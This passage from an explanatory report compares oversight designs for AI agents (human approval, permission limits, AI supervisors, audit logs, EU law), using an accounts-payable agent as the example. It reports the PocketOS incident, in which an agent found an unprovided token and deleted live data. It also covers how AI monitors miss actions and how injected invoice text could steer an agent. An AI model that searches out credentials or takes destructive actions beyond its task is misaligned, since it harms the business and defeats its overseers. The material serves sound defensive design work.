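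**Permission limits** would have been the most reliable protection if they had applied to the token, the file or the network. A token that worked only in staging couldn't have deleted live data. A sandbox could have kept the agent from opening the file or contacting Railway. A list of approved tools wouldn't have stopped the agent if it included a general command line, because the agent contacted Railway directly with an ordinary command.

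Crane and Railway disagree about whether a suitable token existed. Crane writes that every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. These options limit where a token works. Crane needed a token that could change live domains but not delete live data, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that users connect to Railway. A narrower token might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

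**Human approval** would have worked if Cursor had paused before running the command and the person had understood it. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, but nothing that marked the volume as live. A developer working in staging could have made the same guess as the agent. Crane wants the hosting company to ask for confirmation through a separate channel, such as email or text message. This check would work regardless of the agent's settings, and the message could name the live database.

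**An AI supervisor** like the one in auto mode would probably have blocked the command, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its rules also forbid searching for credentials that the user didn't provide. But auto mode lets an agent read files without review, so the supervisor might not have checked the step in which the agent found the token. It could then have stopped the agent only at the delete command, and it misses some actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

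The 48-hour delay wouldn't have prevented the deletion under any of the three designs, but it would have made the mistake easy to reverse.

### Execution inside the application or direct access

In the PocketOS case, the agent had direct access to the hosting company's controls. The Bounded Autonomy Layer instead keeps execution inside the business application, while the agent's planning runs remotely.

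Sohail and Haider's design limits the data that leaves the application. The remote planner receives the names, descriptions and input formats of the permitted actions, along with identifiers for the user, the workspace and the customer company. After an action, it receives a short result. If the action created a client record, the result contains the client's identifier, name and a link, rather than everything the database holds about that client. The code that carries out the action and checks permissions stays in the application.

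When an agent queries the database directly, the model's provider receives whatever the query returns. A query for "Northwind" could return every column in the supplier table, including bank details and notes that the payment doesn't require. Anyone who stole the database password could also bypass the application's checks.

The planner still receives some confidential data in Sohail and Haider's design. It gets what the user types and, when a search matches several clients, every matching client's record with details that tell them apart. The clarification step that prevents a wrong payment therefore reveals records the task doesn't need. The application could show the choices directly to the employee and return only the selected identifier to the planner, but the planner would then have less information for its next message. Sohail and Haider studied safety, speed and completed tasks, so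 their trial doesn't show how much less data leaves the application.

Direct access is more flexible. An analyst might ask an agent to find every supplier whose bank account changed before an unusual payment, and the application may have no action for that. A read-only copy of the database without bank details or personal notes could serve many such requests. Payments are better suited to execution inside the application because they need few inputs and can do lasting harm.

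Even so, an application's limits cover only actions that go through it. If the accounts-payable agent can also run commands on an employee's laptop and finds a database password there, it can bypass every action contract. PocketOS shows that an agent may look for such a credential when its normal access fails. A company that adopts this design should also remove old tokens and passwords from places the agent can read.

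### Reviews by an outside company

If the agent's model provider also runs the AI supervisor, no additional company has to receive the invoice. A supervisor run by another company exposes the invoice to both, but two models from different developers may make fewer of the same mistakes. A company may therefore have to choose between a more independent reviewer and sharing the invoice with fewer companies.

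Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows how much the details of a service matter. Anthropic offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store their data after the model has responded, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. The arrangement doesn't cover every product. Together with Anthropic's policies for Claude Code, it gives these retention periods:

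| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions of business customers | 30 days as standard |
| Direct requests to a Claude model under zero data retention | Not stored after the response |
| Data from code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days |
| Transcripts from Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents | Until the customer deletes them |
| Sessions flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to two years, even under zero data retention |
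| Conversations that users send with a Claude Code bug report | Five years |

An employee who reports a bug in Claude Code may send Anthropic the full conversation, including any supplier details in it, although an administrator can turn bug reporting off. Claude Code may keep sessions on the employee's computer for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't train its models on business customers' Claude Code data unless they agree.

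Zero data retention is enabled separately for each organisation's account. If a company opens a new account for a subsidiary, it has to ask Anthropic to enable it for that account too. Outside tools that the agent calls have their own retention policies, so a document-scanning service might keep the Northwind invoice after Anthropic has deleted it.

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider instead. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* indicates that auto mode works there with certain models. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that zero data retention for Claude Code covers only Anthropic's own platform, and that customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry must check those providers' policies. Relying on the provider's policies can be convenient if the company already keeps its financial records there and has approved the provider's terms.

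Anthropic lets customers of its direct model service choose where it processes a request, and a company bound by rules on data location should also ask where any copies and backups are stored. The company could keep the reviewer's copy of the invoice in house by running a small reviewing model on its own servers. That model might miss more errors, though, and if the agent uses an outside provider, it will already have sent the invoice there.

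## Accountability, audit and law

If the accounts-payable agent mistakenly sends $48,000 to Northwind Ltd instead of Northwind Logistics, the company still owes Northwind Logistics the full amount, whether a clerk, a payment limit or a second model failed to catch the error. The company can ask Northwind Ltd to return the money, and its contract with the agent's vendor may let it recover part of the loss. Inside the company, it matters a great deal which check failed, because managers and auditors will want someone to explain the payment, and nobody can discipline or sue an AI model.

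### Who has to explain the payment

Under human approval, the clerk who approves a payment is responsible for it, but under bounded autonomy, responsibility depends on what went wrong. Suppose the company had set its payment cap at $60,000. The finance manager who chose that figure would be responsible for the decision that smaller payments need no review, and the engineer who wrote the rule would be responsible for whether the software enforces it.

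The vendor of an AI supervisor usually trains the model and writes its default instructions, but the customer chooses to rely on it and decides which actions it reviews. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both publish miss rates, a customer can hardly argue that it didn't know the supervisor could fail.

A vendor may be partly to blame for an incident without bearing any of the loss. After the PocketOS deletion, car-rental firms were missing bookings, regardless of who was at fault.

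In the enterprise architecture by Yu and colleagues, a company assigns ownership and accountability at the design stage. COSO, a committee sponsored by five bodies for accountants, auditors and finance executives, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) similarly recommends that every AI tool have a named owner with authority to change it and responsibility for its results. It also suggests a chart showing who is responsible for each important part, such as the model's instructions. For the accounts-payable agent, the chart should also name whoever decides how many requests each clerk reviews.

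### Blaming the clerk

Recording who approved an action tells investigators whom to question. A clerk who approves a payment, for example, can later describe what was on the screen, and has a reason to open the invoice before approving because someone may ask about it. Naming the clerk also stops everyone else from saying that "the system" made the payment. COSO wants companies to set consequences for negligent oversight, which requires knowing who was responsible for the oversight.

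Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, though developers and the companies that deploy agents should share it. Companies tell users in product messages to check for mistakes but rarely give them the means to do so. Governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. If this objection is right, blaming the employee who approved an action shifts responsibility away from the people who chose the agent, the approval screen and the workload.

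The same paper argues that the clerk's position gets worse with time. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators have for the moment when they must step in. A clerk who hasn't prepared a payment by hand for two years may no longer notice an odd invoice. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use. These proposals come from research on automation in general, and the paper doesn't test them on people who approve agents' payments.

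A clerk who reviews ten payments a day, with the invoices open and the freedom to refuse, can fairly be held responsible for a wrong approval. If the clerk gets 400 requests a day and sees only a name and an amount for each, the manager who arranged the work should be responsible for a wrong approval. To tell these cases apart afterwards, the company has to record what the screen showed, how many requests the clerk handled that day and how long each one stayed open.

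The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that evidence of oversight under EU rules includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalation. It doesn't consider an organisational chart proof of oversight.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor examining the Northwind payment wants to know whether it happened and whether the company's rules allowed it. A bank statement or an activity log can show that it happened. Fatmi argues that activity logs can't show whether the system should have allowed an action, because they don't record the exact request and the conditions at the time of the decision.

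Faramesh, Fatmi's authorisation layer, keeps a separate record of each decision. Each record contains a fingerprint of the request, the policy version, a fingerprint of the system's state (such as the budget used so far), the decision and the time. In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an email, and version 12 of the policy refers the request to a person. If the same request is run again, Faramesh gives the same answer when the policy and state are unchanged, but refuses the request when the policy is tighter or the state has changed.

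Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a changed record no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. This protects the log only if someone other than its administrator holds a recent fingerprint, because an administrator with full control could rebuild every later record to match. The company also has to keep the underlying data, because a fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy of the budget figures is genuine but can't recreate them.

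A decision to allow a payment doesn't prove that the money moved. The auditor should check each decision against the bank statement, and each payment on the statement against the decision records. A payment without a decision means somebody or something bypassed the check, and two payments for one decision mean the agent probably ran the same step twice. In the architecture by Yu and colleagues, each component keeps the authoritative record of its own work, and a separate component links the records. Raghav and colleagues let a policy decision carry an obligation to write an audit record, so even a payment that passes every rule leaves evidence.

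The three designs leave different gaps even when the records are complete:

| | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the clerk read it |
| Permission limits | Which rule allowed the payment, and that the same inputs give the same result | Whether this was the payment the employee meant |
| AI supervisor | The verdict, the stated reasons, and the model and instructions in use | Whether those reasons explain the verdict, and whether the model would repeat it |

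A company with permission limits could therefore prove that it followed its own rules while it paid the wrong supplier.

For AI systems with a significant impact, COSO recommends logs that include prompts, outputs, and the model's version and settings. It says the goal is traceability, and that the amount of documentation should match the importance of the process.

### An AI supervisor as the second party

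Separation of duties is the rule that nobody both initiates and approves a payment. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to notice mistakes.

An agent can make a breach of separation of duties hard to see. If an employee types "pay the outstanding Northwind invoice" and then confirms the agent's request, the log shows an instruction, a proposal and an approval, but the same employee gave both the instruction and the approval. A service account that can both create and release payments causes a similar problem. The payment service should reject an approval from whoever gave the instruction. The trading prototype by Yu and colleagues has a similar safeguard, requiring a second person to approve an override.

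There is some support for letting an AI supervisor act as the second party, since the supervisor didn't prepare the payment and COSO accepts automated checks in comparable work. COSO lists comparing the outputs of several independent models as one way to check an AI system. In one of its examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts. It posts a match without individual review if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and everything else goes to a person.

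Separation of duties helps prevent fraud, but an AI supervisor follows whatever instructions its administrator writes. If one person can edit the instructions of both the agent and the supervisor, that person controls both the request for a payment and its approval. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to review its output. Where the consequences are significant, it also advises keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

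An AI supervisor therefore looks reasonable as an extra check for mistakes. Before it replaces the second person, the company should at least put the agent and the supervisor under different people, neither of whom can initiate payments. The two models should preferably also come from different developers.

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial control works. This can be the case even when a person approves the result. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. Management is not relying on the AI if the control's owner repeats the match on all or some of the items and documents the result.

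A clerk who approves the Northwind payment because the AI supervisor marked it safe is therefore relying on the supervisor, even though the log names the clerk. COSO would then expect the company to document the supervisor's instructions, settings and model version, justify how it samples decisions, and show that someone resolved the exceptions. A clerk who compares the invoice with the payee provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

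### Changing the limits and the supervisor

Suppose an administrator raises an agent's payment cap from $10,000 to $50,000 at noon, the agent pays $48,000 at 12:10, and the administrator restores the original cap at 12:30. Every payment that day complied with the rule in force at the time. An auditor would find the problem only by checking the rule's change history or by noticing an unfamiliar policy version in a decision record.

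COSO advises companies to treat an AI system's instructions and thresholds as controlled settings, with a version history, an approval process and a plan for reversing a change. In its reconciliation example, a new posting threshold needs approval from more than one person, logged evidence and a check of sample transactions afterwards. It also lists the risk of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually loosens a threshold and ends up automating too much.

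If the company has a good reason to exceed the payment cap, someone other than the requester should approve that one payment, and the company should keep the reason with the transaction record. A "don't ask again" button is riskier because it lets one employee in a hurry change a limit permanently. For payments, the company could turn the button off or send each request to skip future approvals to the owner of the rule.

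Changes to fixed rules are easy to test before they take effect. Faramesh can evaluate past requests under a new policy without rerunning the agent. A finance department that wanted a lower cap could apply it to last quarter's payments and count how many it would have blocked. Faramesh also has a "shadow mode", which evaluates requests and records the results without enforcing them.

An AI supervisor needs a larger test because it may judge the same payment differently on different days. The department could keep a set of correct and incorrect payments and run each one several times under the old and new instructions. Anthropic's failed attempts to improve auto mode's instructions showed that even sensible-looking changes need this kind of test. In COSO's example of an AI model that monitors expenses, people compare a retrained version with the old one, and the control's owner and the reviewers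 sign off before the retrained version goes live.

Vendors also change their models. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software makes the results worse. Quarterly monitoring reveals the problem, and the team returns to the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a bad update could go unnoticed for almost three months. Customers of a hosted AI supervisor may also be unable to return to an old version. They should ask the vendor for notice of changes and rerun their own tests after each one.

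### Article 14 and its postponement

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Paying a supplier's bill isn't a listed use, so the accounts-payable agent would normally fall outside these rules. An agent that screens job applicants would fall within them, and so might software that scores clerks' approvals to judge their performance.

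The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for these listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use on the date that applies to it must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

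Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

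Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The closest it comes is requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, and national or EU law can make exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, people could supervise an agent that acts within fixed limits, with help from an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer couldn't replace them, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons".

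The power to reverse an agent's output is of little use once the bank has sent the money or the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. For irreversible actions like these, a company might need to impose a delay or require prior approval for its oversight to be effective, even though Article 14 doesn't name either measure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

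"Necessary support" may matter most to the clerk with 400 requests, because a provider can display a warning about automation bias but only the employer can reduce the workload.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could apply when an agent rejects a person's loan application. It wouldn't apply to the Northwind payment, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

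The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Human involvement can therefore begin after the agent has decided. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so companies should check the wording in force.

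Adding an AI supervisor doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision made by two models is still based solely on automated processing. Adding a human approver might, but European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

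In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company that has an employee approve whatever its agent recommends could face the same argument.

### Guidance and its limits

Most official advice on agents isn't binding. According to KPMG (2026), COSO's formal frameworks set authoritative expectations, and guidance such as COSO's generative AI paper helps companies apply them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use.

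Singapore's framework for agents and the joint advice from five countries' cybersecurity agencies take a similar approach. NIST's project on agent identity would mainly help an auditor trace a payment.

| Text | Status | Does it demand human approval of every action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications |
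| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now for significant decisions about people | No, but it restricts fully automated decisions |
| COSO on generative AI | Guidance | No, review should match the risk |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | No, approval at defined checkpoints, such as irreversible actions |
| Five countries' cybersecurity advice | Guidance | No, review or approval of high-impact actions |
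| NIST's project on agent identity | In development | No, it concerns identity and access |

Guidance can still affect a dispute. If a company let an agent make large payments without review and lost a supplier's money, the supplier's lawyers could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Rulings and audits that would settle the open points

The amended AI Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying several of its requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. The guidelines could clarify whether a company must measure how many errors its reviewers catch, or whether naming and training them is enough. They could also clarify when a new model or rewritten supervisor instructions count as a significant change of design. Companies update agents so often that the exemption for older systems might last for years or only weeks, depending on which updates count.

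A court could clarify what counts as human involvement under Article 22. The most useful case would involve a reviewer who had the power to refuse requests but approved nearly all of them within seconds. If the court counted those approvals as human involvement, a log of who approved each request might be enough. If it didn't, companies would need evidence that reviewers had the time and information to disagree.

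The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, could clarify how separation of duties applies to AI supervisors by stating whether one may give the second approval for a payment and who must control it. A clean audit at one company would be much weaker evidence, because the auditor may have relied on other controls, such as a monthly comparison of payments with invoices. The evidence would be stronger if several audit firms tested an AI supervisor as the only second check on payments and published what evidence they accepted and why.

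## Matching the check to the action

Under official guidance, companies should match human review to risk, but they decide how risky each action is. Reading an invoice changes nothing, so requiring a clerk to approve it each time would waste time, whereas changing a supplier's bank details can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Many designers therefore want to combine three controls. Fixed limits apply to everything the agent does, an AI supervisor reviews actions that require judgment, and a person approves the few that could do serious harm.

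Layered checks help only if they catch different errors, and Anthropic's testers caught very little that its AI reviewer had missed. Layering also depends on sorting actions correctly, because an action in the wrong group gets the wrong check every time.

### What to sort by

Choosing a check usually starts with whether someone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For fields such as healthcare, it proposes permissions that adapt to the risk. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system. In the PocketOS case, Railway allowed time to undo deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API.

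The size of the possible harm matters too. Anthropic graded real sessions on a severity scale that combined the size of the harm with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

A third criterion is the environment, since deleting a test copy is usually harmless. The software should look up which environment the target belongs to instead of relying on where the agent is working. PocketOS's agent was working in the test environment when it deleted live data.

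The right check for an action can depend on how clearly the employee requested it. "Pay invoice 4471" identifies one invoice, but "pay the outstanding Northwind invoice" is ambiguous if two companies share that name. An unclear request should lead to a stricter check or a question to the employee.

Podala Narasimha also wants human approval when a single session combines content from outsiders, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The accounts-payable agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' invoices, sees bank details and sends money. He suggests splitting such work between two agents. One would read the invoice and pass on only the amount, invoice number and account number. The other would prepare the payment without seeing the invoice's text, which could contain hidden instructions.

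Someone also has to apply these criteria to each tool. Yan tested whether a model could do this from a tool's name, description and input format. On 100 unseen tools, the model chose exactly the same action labels as human annotators for 69% and agreed on the main action for 90%. Yan chose to include ambiguous tools, so an ordinary set might be easier. But if the model labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the tool's actions may run without the check they need. The labels also apply to the tool rather than to each call, so "create payment" gets the same label for $48 as for $48,000. A finance department with a dozen tools should probably have a person label them and set the amounts at which checks apply.

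### Hard tasks and harmful ones

How closely an agent is supervised should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, rather than on how hard the task is. A report on three years of spending with 400 suppliers might take the agent hundreds of queries, but if a manager checks the report before using it, the only harm from a mistake is the time needed to correct it. Deleting the supplier file by mistake could do more harm, even though it might take only one command.

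The trading prototype by Yu and colleagues shows the same mismatch on a small scale. The longest task, a question about how a portfolio's carbon intensity had changed since the previous year, took 39 to 41 exchanges between the system's components. It needed no approval because it only read data. A request for a trade that broke two of the fund's limits took 33 exchanges and had to wait for a second person's approval.

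Difficulty affects how often an agent makes mistakes, so it is one part of estimating risk. But it is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do, and agents also get easy things wrong, such as which of the companies named Northwind sent an invoice.

It may be more useful to ask whether anyone can verify the result. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends that smaller companies begin with frequent, digital tasks that have verifiable results and little potential for harm, such as checking an invoice against the order and the delivery receipt. It advises against starting with high-value payments made without human approval. This is a position paper with no field study, but its advice fits the evidence that reviewers do better when they have something to compare the result against.

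### A table for servers

For agents that manage servers, Podala Narasimha sorts actions by type and environment. Staging is the last test environment before production, the live system.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
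| Act, such as restarting an application | Automatic | Notify someone | Human approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting an application | Human approval | Human approval | Forbidden |

The second row may be the most useful. Podala Narasimha wants every tool that makes changes directly to have an alternative that only proposes them, so the agent needs direct access less often.

In production, the server refuses a deletion even if someone has approved it, so a tired engineer can't bypass the limit by clicking "approve". The team can still make the deletion through a reviewed pull request.

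The table doesn't distinguish between restarting a minor internal tool and restarting the payment system, and it has no place for an AI supervisor. It also always lets the agent read without approval, which makes sense for preventing damage but not for protecting confidential data, so his design removes passwords and personal data from logs before the agent sees them. For a future test, he suggests counting and timing the approvals per incident under each arrangement, which would show whether the table sends people too many actions to approve.

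The columns don't suit a finance department well, because an accounts-payable agent does nearly all its useful work in the live accounts, so almost every action falls in the last column. The department has to sort actions largely by the amount of money involved, rather than by environment as with servers.

### From a use case to its checks

Yu and colleagues don't assign a check to each type of action. They start with what the business has decided about a use case, then add a control only where a stated condition applies. Their conditions include these:

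| Condition | Control |
|---|---|
| The action has a consequential effect outside the agent | A policy check or human approval before it runs |
| The agent runs untrusted or high-risk code | A sandbox |
| The action runs later or through another agent | Short-lived authority, with a new check at the time of execution |
| A task needs a person's input | A way to pause and resume |
| A task makes several changes and could fail partway | Steps that undo the earlier changes |

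For the trading prototype, the business decisions were the fund's limits and the rule that a second person approves any override. Because submitting a trade is consequential, the researchers added a policy check and an approval step. They left out a sandbox because the agent used only trusted in-house services. They also left out a queue for long-running work because each request finished in under a minute.

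They then asked the system seven questions, three times each. Each control activated only when its condition applied, so questions that only required reading data triggered neither. Conventional software supplied the portfolio's figures to the compliance check, so the model couldn't get a trade cleared by making up a holding.

With this method, every control and every omission has a written reason, which is an advantage. If the company later adds an outside tool, someone can see that the reason for having no sandbox no longer holds. But the method doesn't define "consequential", and the hard part is deciding whether a payment of $500 or $5,000 counts. The researchers also tested their own design on only 21 runs, with an invented set of fund limits.

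The written procedures that agents follow also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives a worked example of an accounts-payable agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent's procedure requires a procurement review only from $50,000, but the company's current policy requires one above $25,000. The agent ignores a flag on the supplier's record calling for the review, because the procedure doesn't mention the flag. If the payment service had enforced the current threshold, it would have required the review despite the outdated procedure.

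### Six actions in accounts payable

The table below sorts six of the accounts-payable agent's actions. The amounts are illustrative. Each action also has a fixed limit, whichever check it gets.

| Action | Check | Fixed limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Automatic | Read-only access to this company's invoices | Reading changes nothing |
| Match it to an order | Automatic | The agent can record a match but not mark the invoice as approved | A clerk can undo a wrong match before any money moves |
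| Draft a payment | Automatic | Drafts can't reach the bank | A draft is only a proposal |
| Pay a known supplier $200 | AI-reviewed | $500 per payment and $2,000 a day, to an account that matches the invoice and hasn't changed for 30 days | The loss would be small, but a rule can't tell whether an employee asked to hold the payment |
| Pay $48,000 | Human-approved | The approval covers only this payee, account and amount | The loss would be large and hard to recover |
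| Change a supplier's bank details | Forbidden | The agent's credentials don't allow it | One wrong change would misdirect every later payment |

Human approval is a weak check on changes to a supplier's bank details, though some companies might prefer it. If a fraudster sends a letter with new details, the approval screen would show the letter and the matching change, and both would look fine. Bank details rarely change, so having an agent update them would save little time. The agent can instead pass the request to a clerk, who phones the supplier, and a second employee can then confirm the change.

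The daily limit stops the agent from splitting the $48,000 into small payments.

An automatic step can also mislead the person who approves a later one. Suppose the agent wrongly matches the $48,000 invoice to an order from Northwind Ltd. If the approval screen then shows "matched to order", the clerk may take the agent's error for independent confirmation.

### Mixed designs in use

Several of Anthropic's customers combine the designs. A team at Adobe uses agents to build and check the pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The agents run in auto mode, so an AI supervisor checks their steps. According to Anthropic, engineers then receive the finished pull requests for review.

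Gusto uses all three designs. According to Vorwerck, its agents reach outside tools through a proxy that restricts their permissions and inspects prompts, and auto mode reviews their actions. Vorwerck also says one engineer switches back to manual approval for live infrastructure. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager set his own copy not to approve messages to other people, such as emails and Slack posts. The choice makes sense under the criteria above, because a message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

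These accounts all come from Anthropic, which chose customers who were happy with its product. They show what some companies are willing to delegate, but none reports how many harmful actions got through.

The most detailed figures from outside software development come from Pan and Hou, who tested their own platform for chain businesses. Besides holding risky tool calls for human approval, the platform gives each task a risk score:

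risk = 0.35 × type of operation + 0.25 × number of objects + 0.25 × crosses a boundary + 0.15 × recent failure rate

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1. The operation type factor is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change and 0.7 for a batch of changes. The boundary factor is 1 if the task spans several brands or locations. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 tasks that experts had labelled.

Low-risk tasks skip the AI reviewer. Tasks that change data get a review before they run, and the riskiest also get a check of the result afterwards. A task can move to stricter checks partway through, as 8.2% did, but the agent doing the work can't move it back.

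On the 537 real tasks, the arrangements compared as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Risky operations that ran without review | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 seconds | $0.042 |
| Every check on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 seconds | $0.098 |
| Checks matched to risk | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 seconds | $0.041 |
| Checks matched to risk, no AI reviewer | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 seconds | $0.039 |

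Compared with applying every check to every task, matching the checks to the risk nearly halved the time, and the agents completed about 20 more tasks. Pan and Hou attribute the extra failures under full checking to timeouts and needless interruptions. The result is good evidence against full checking.

The evidence on safety is weaker. The third column counts risky operations that nobody reviewed, whether or not they did harm, so removing the reviewer was almost certain to raise the count. The system also put about 3.4% of tasks in the wrong group at first.

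The formula would need changes for accounts payable because it has no term for the amount of money involved. If similar tasks rarely fail, a single payment scores about 0.1 whether it is for $48 or $48,000. A batch of 60 harmless edits to delivery notes would score higher than either payment.

Evidence from people with no stake in a system is harder to find. Koch and Wellbrock cite work by Apostolou and colleagues on industrial companies that demonstrated advanced agents but didn't put them into production because they couldn't verify the output. In many of these settings, human review was the only trusted check. This explains why companies keep people involved, but it doesn't show that those people catch the errors.

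### Freedom earned through approvals

A cautious company might have a clerk approve even the $200 payments at first. After 1,000 approvals without a refusal, the finance manager will want to know whether an AI review alone is now enough. Cheng and Cheng would count this record in the agent's favour, and frequent refusals as a sign that it needs tighter limits. Salerno and colleagues would suspect that the clerk was approving payments out of habit or fatigue.

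A simple calculation supports that suspicion. Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong, and the clerk notices 14% of the wrong ones, the same share as Anthropic's testers. Among 1,000 payments, about five would be wrong, and the clerk would on average refuse fewer than one. The clerk would have about a 50% chance of approving all 1,000. If the clerk noticed 60% of the wrong payments, as Yan's participants did with overreach, that chance would fall to about 5%. A record of 1,000 approvals is therefore weak evidence of a lower error rate if the clerk notices few errors and fairly strong evidence if the clerk notices most of them, but the record doesn't show how many the clerk notices.

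The company needs to measure the agent and the clerk separately. To measure the agent, it could draw a random sample of the payments the agent proposed, including any that the clerk refused. A second clerk would check them against the invoices, with plenty of time and without seeing the earlier decisions. If all 300 payments in a sample are correct, the agent's true error rate is probably below 1%. To measure the first clerk, the company could plant known errors, as in the field trial described earlier. The two results together suggest what to do:

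| | The clerk catches most planted errors | The clerk misses most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is rarely wrong** | Automate the payments and keep checking a sample | Automate them because of the sample, and ignore the approval record |
| **The agent is often wrong** | Keep human approval, because it is preventing losses | Improve the review now, and give the agent no more freedom |

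Even a good record is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an agent can be good at its job and still fall for a prompt injection. The agent may also produce much of the evidence in its own favour. If it writes the summary that the clerk reads before approving, it has influenced its own record.

They propose a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority:

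active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what falls within both. For example, a finance manager could set a ceiling of $2,000 per payment and start the agent with a limit of $500. Good results could raise that limit to as much as $2,000, but only the manager could raise it further.

The manager would also list the changes that don't suspend the permission. The list might include a small software update but not a new model or a new tool. If the vendor replaced the model, the payment service would suspend the permission, even if every payment was still under $500, because the record belonged to a different agent. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if every action passes through the check and the agent can't alter the check. The proof doesn't cover whether a payment under the ceiling goes to the right supplier.

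Other papers propose reducing an agent's autonomy when it is no longer justified. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, which an agent earns separately for each class of task. If its results fall below a threshold, for example after a model upgrade, the software automatically moves it down a level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should keep its authority only while current evidence and conditions justify it.

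*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which the agent can read files and edit the user's own project without asking, but a person must approve every job it submits. The developers may later let the agent resubmit a failed job after a repair without approval, but they first want evidence that it can do this reliably without human correction. They are collecting records of past failures for that purpose.

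Companies under pressure may not wait for such evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure at the companies that build the most advanced models. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit its speed, so each one becomes more tempting to remove. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A finance department may face milder pressure when 400 payments are waiting at the end of a quarter. It should decide well in advance how large a sample it will check, and how many errors it will accept, before it lets the agent pay without a clerk.
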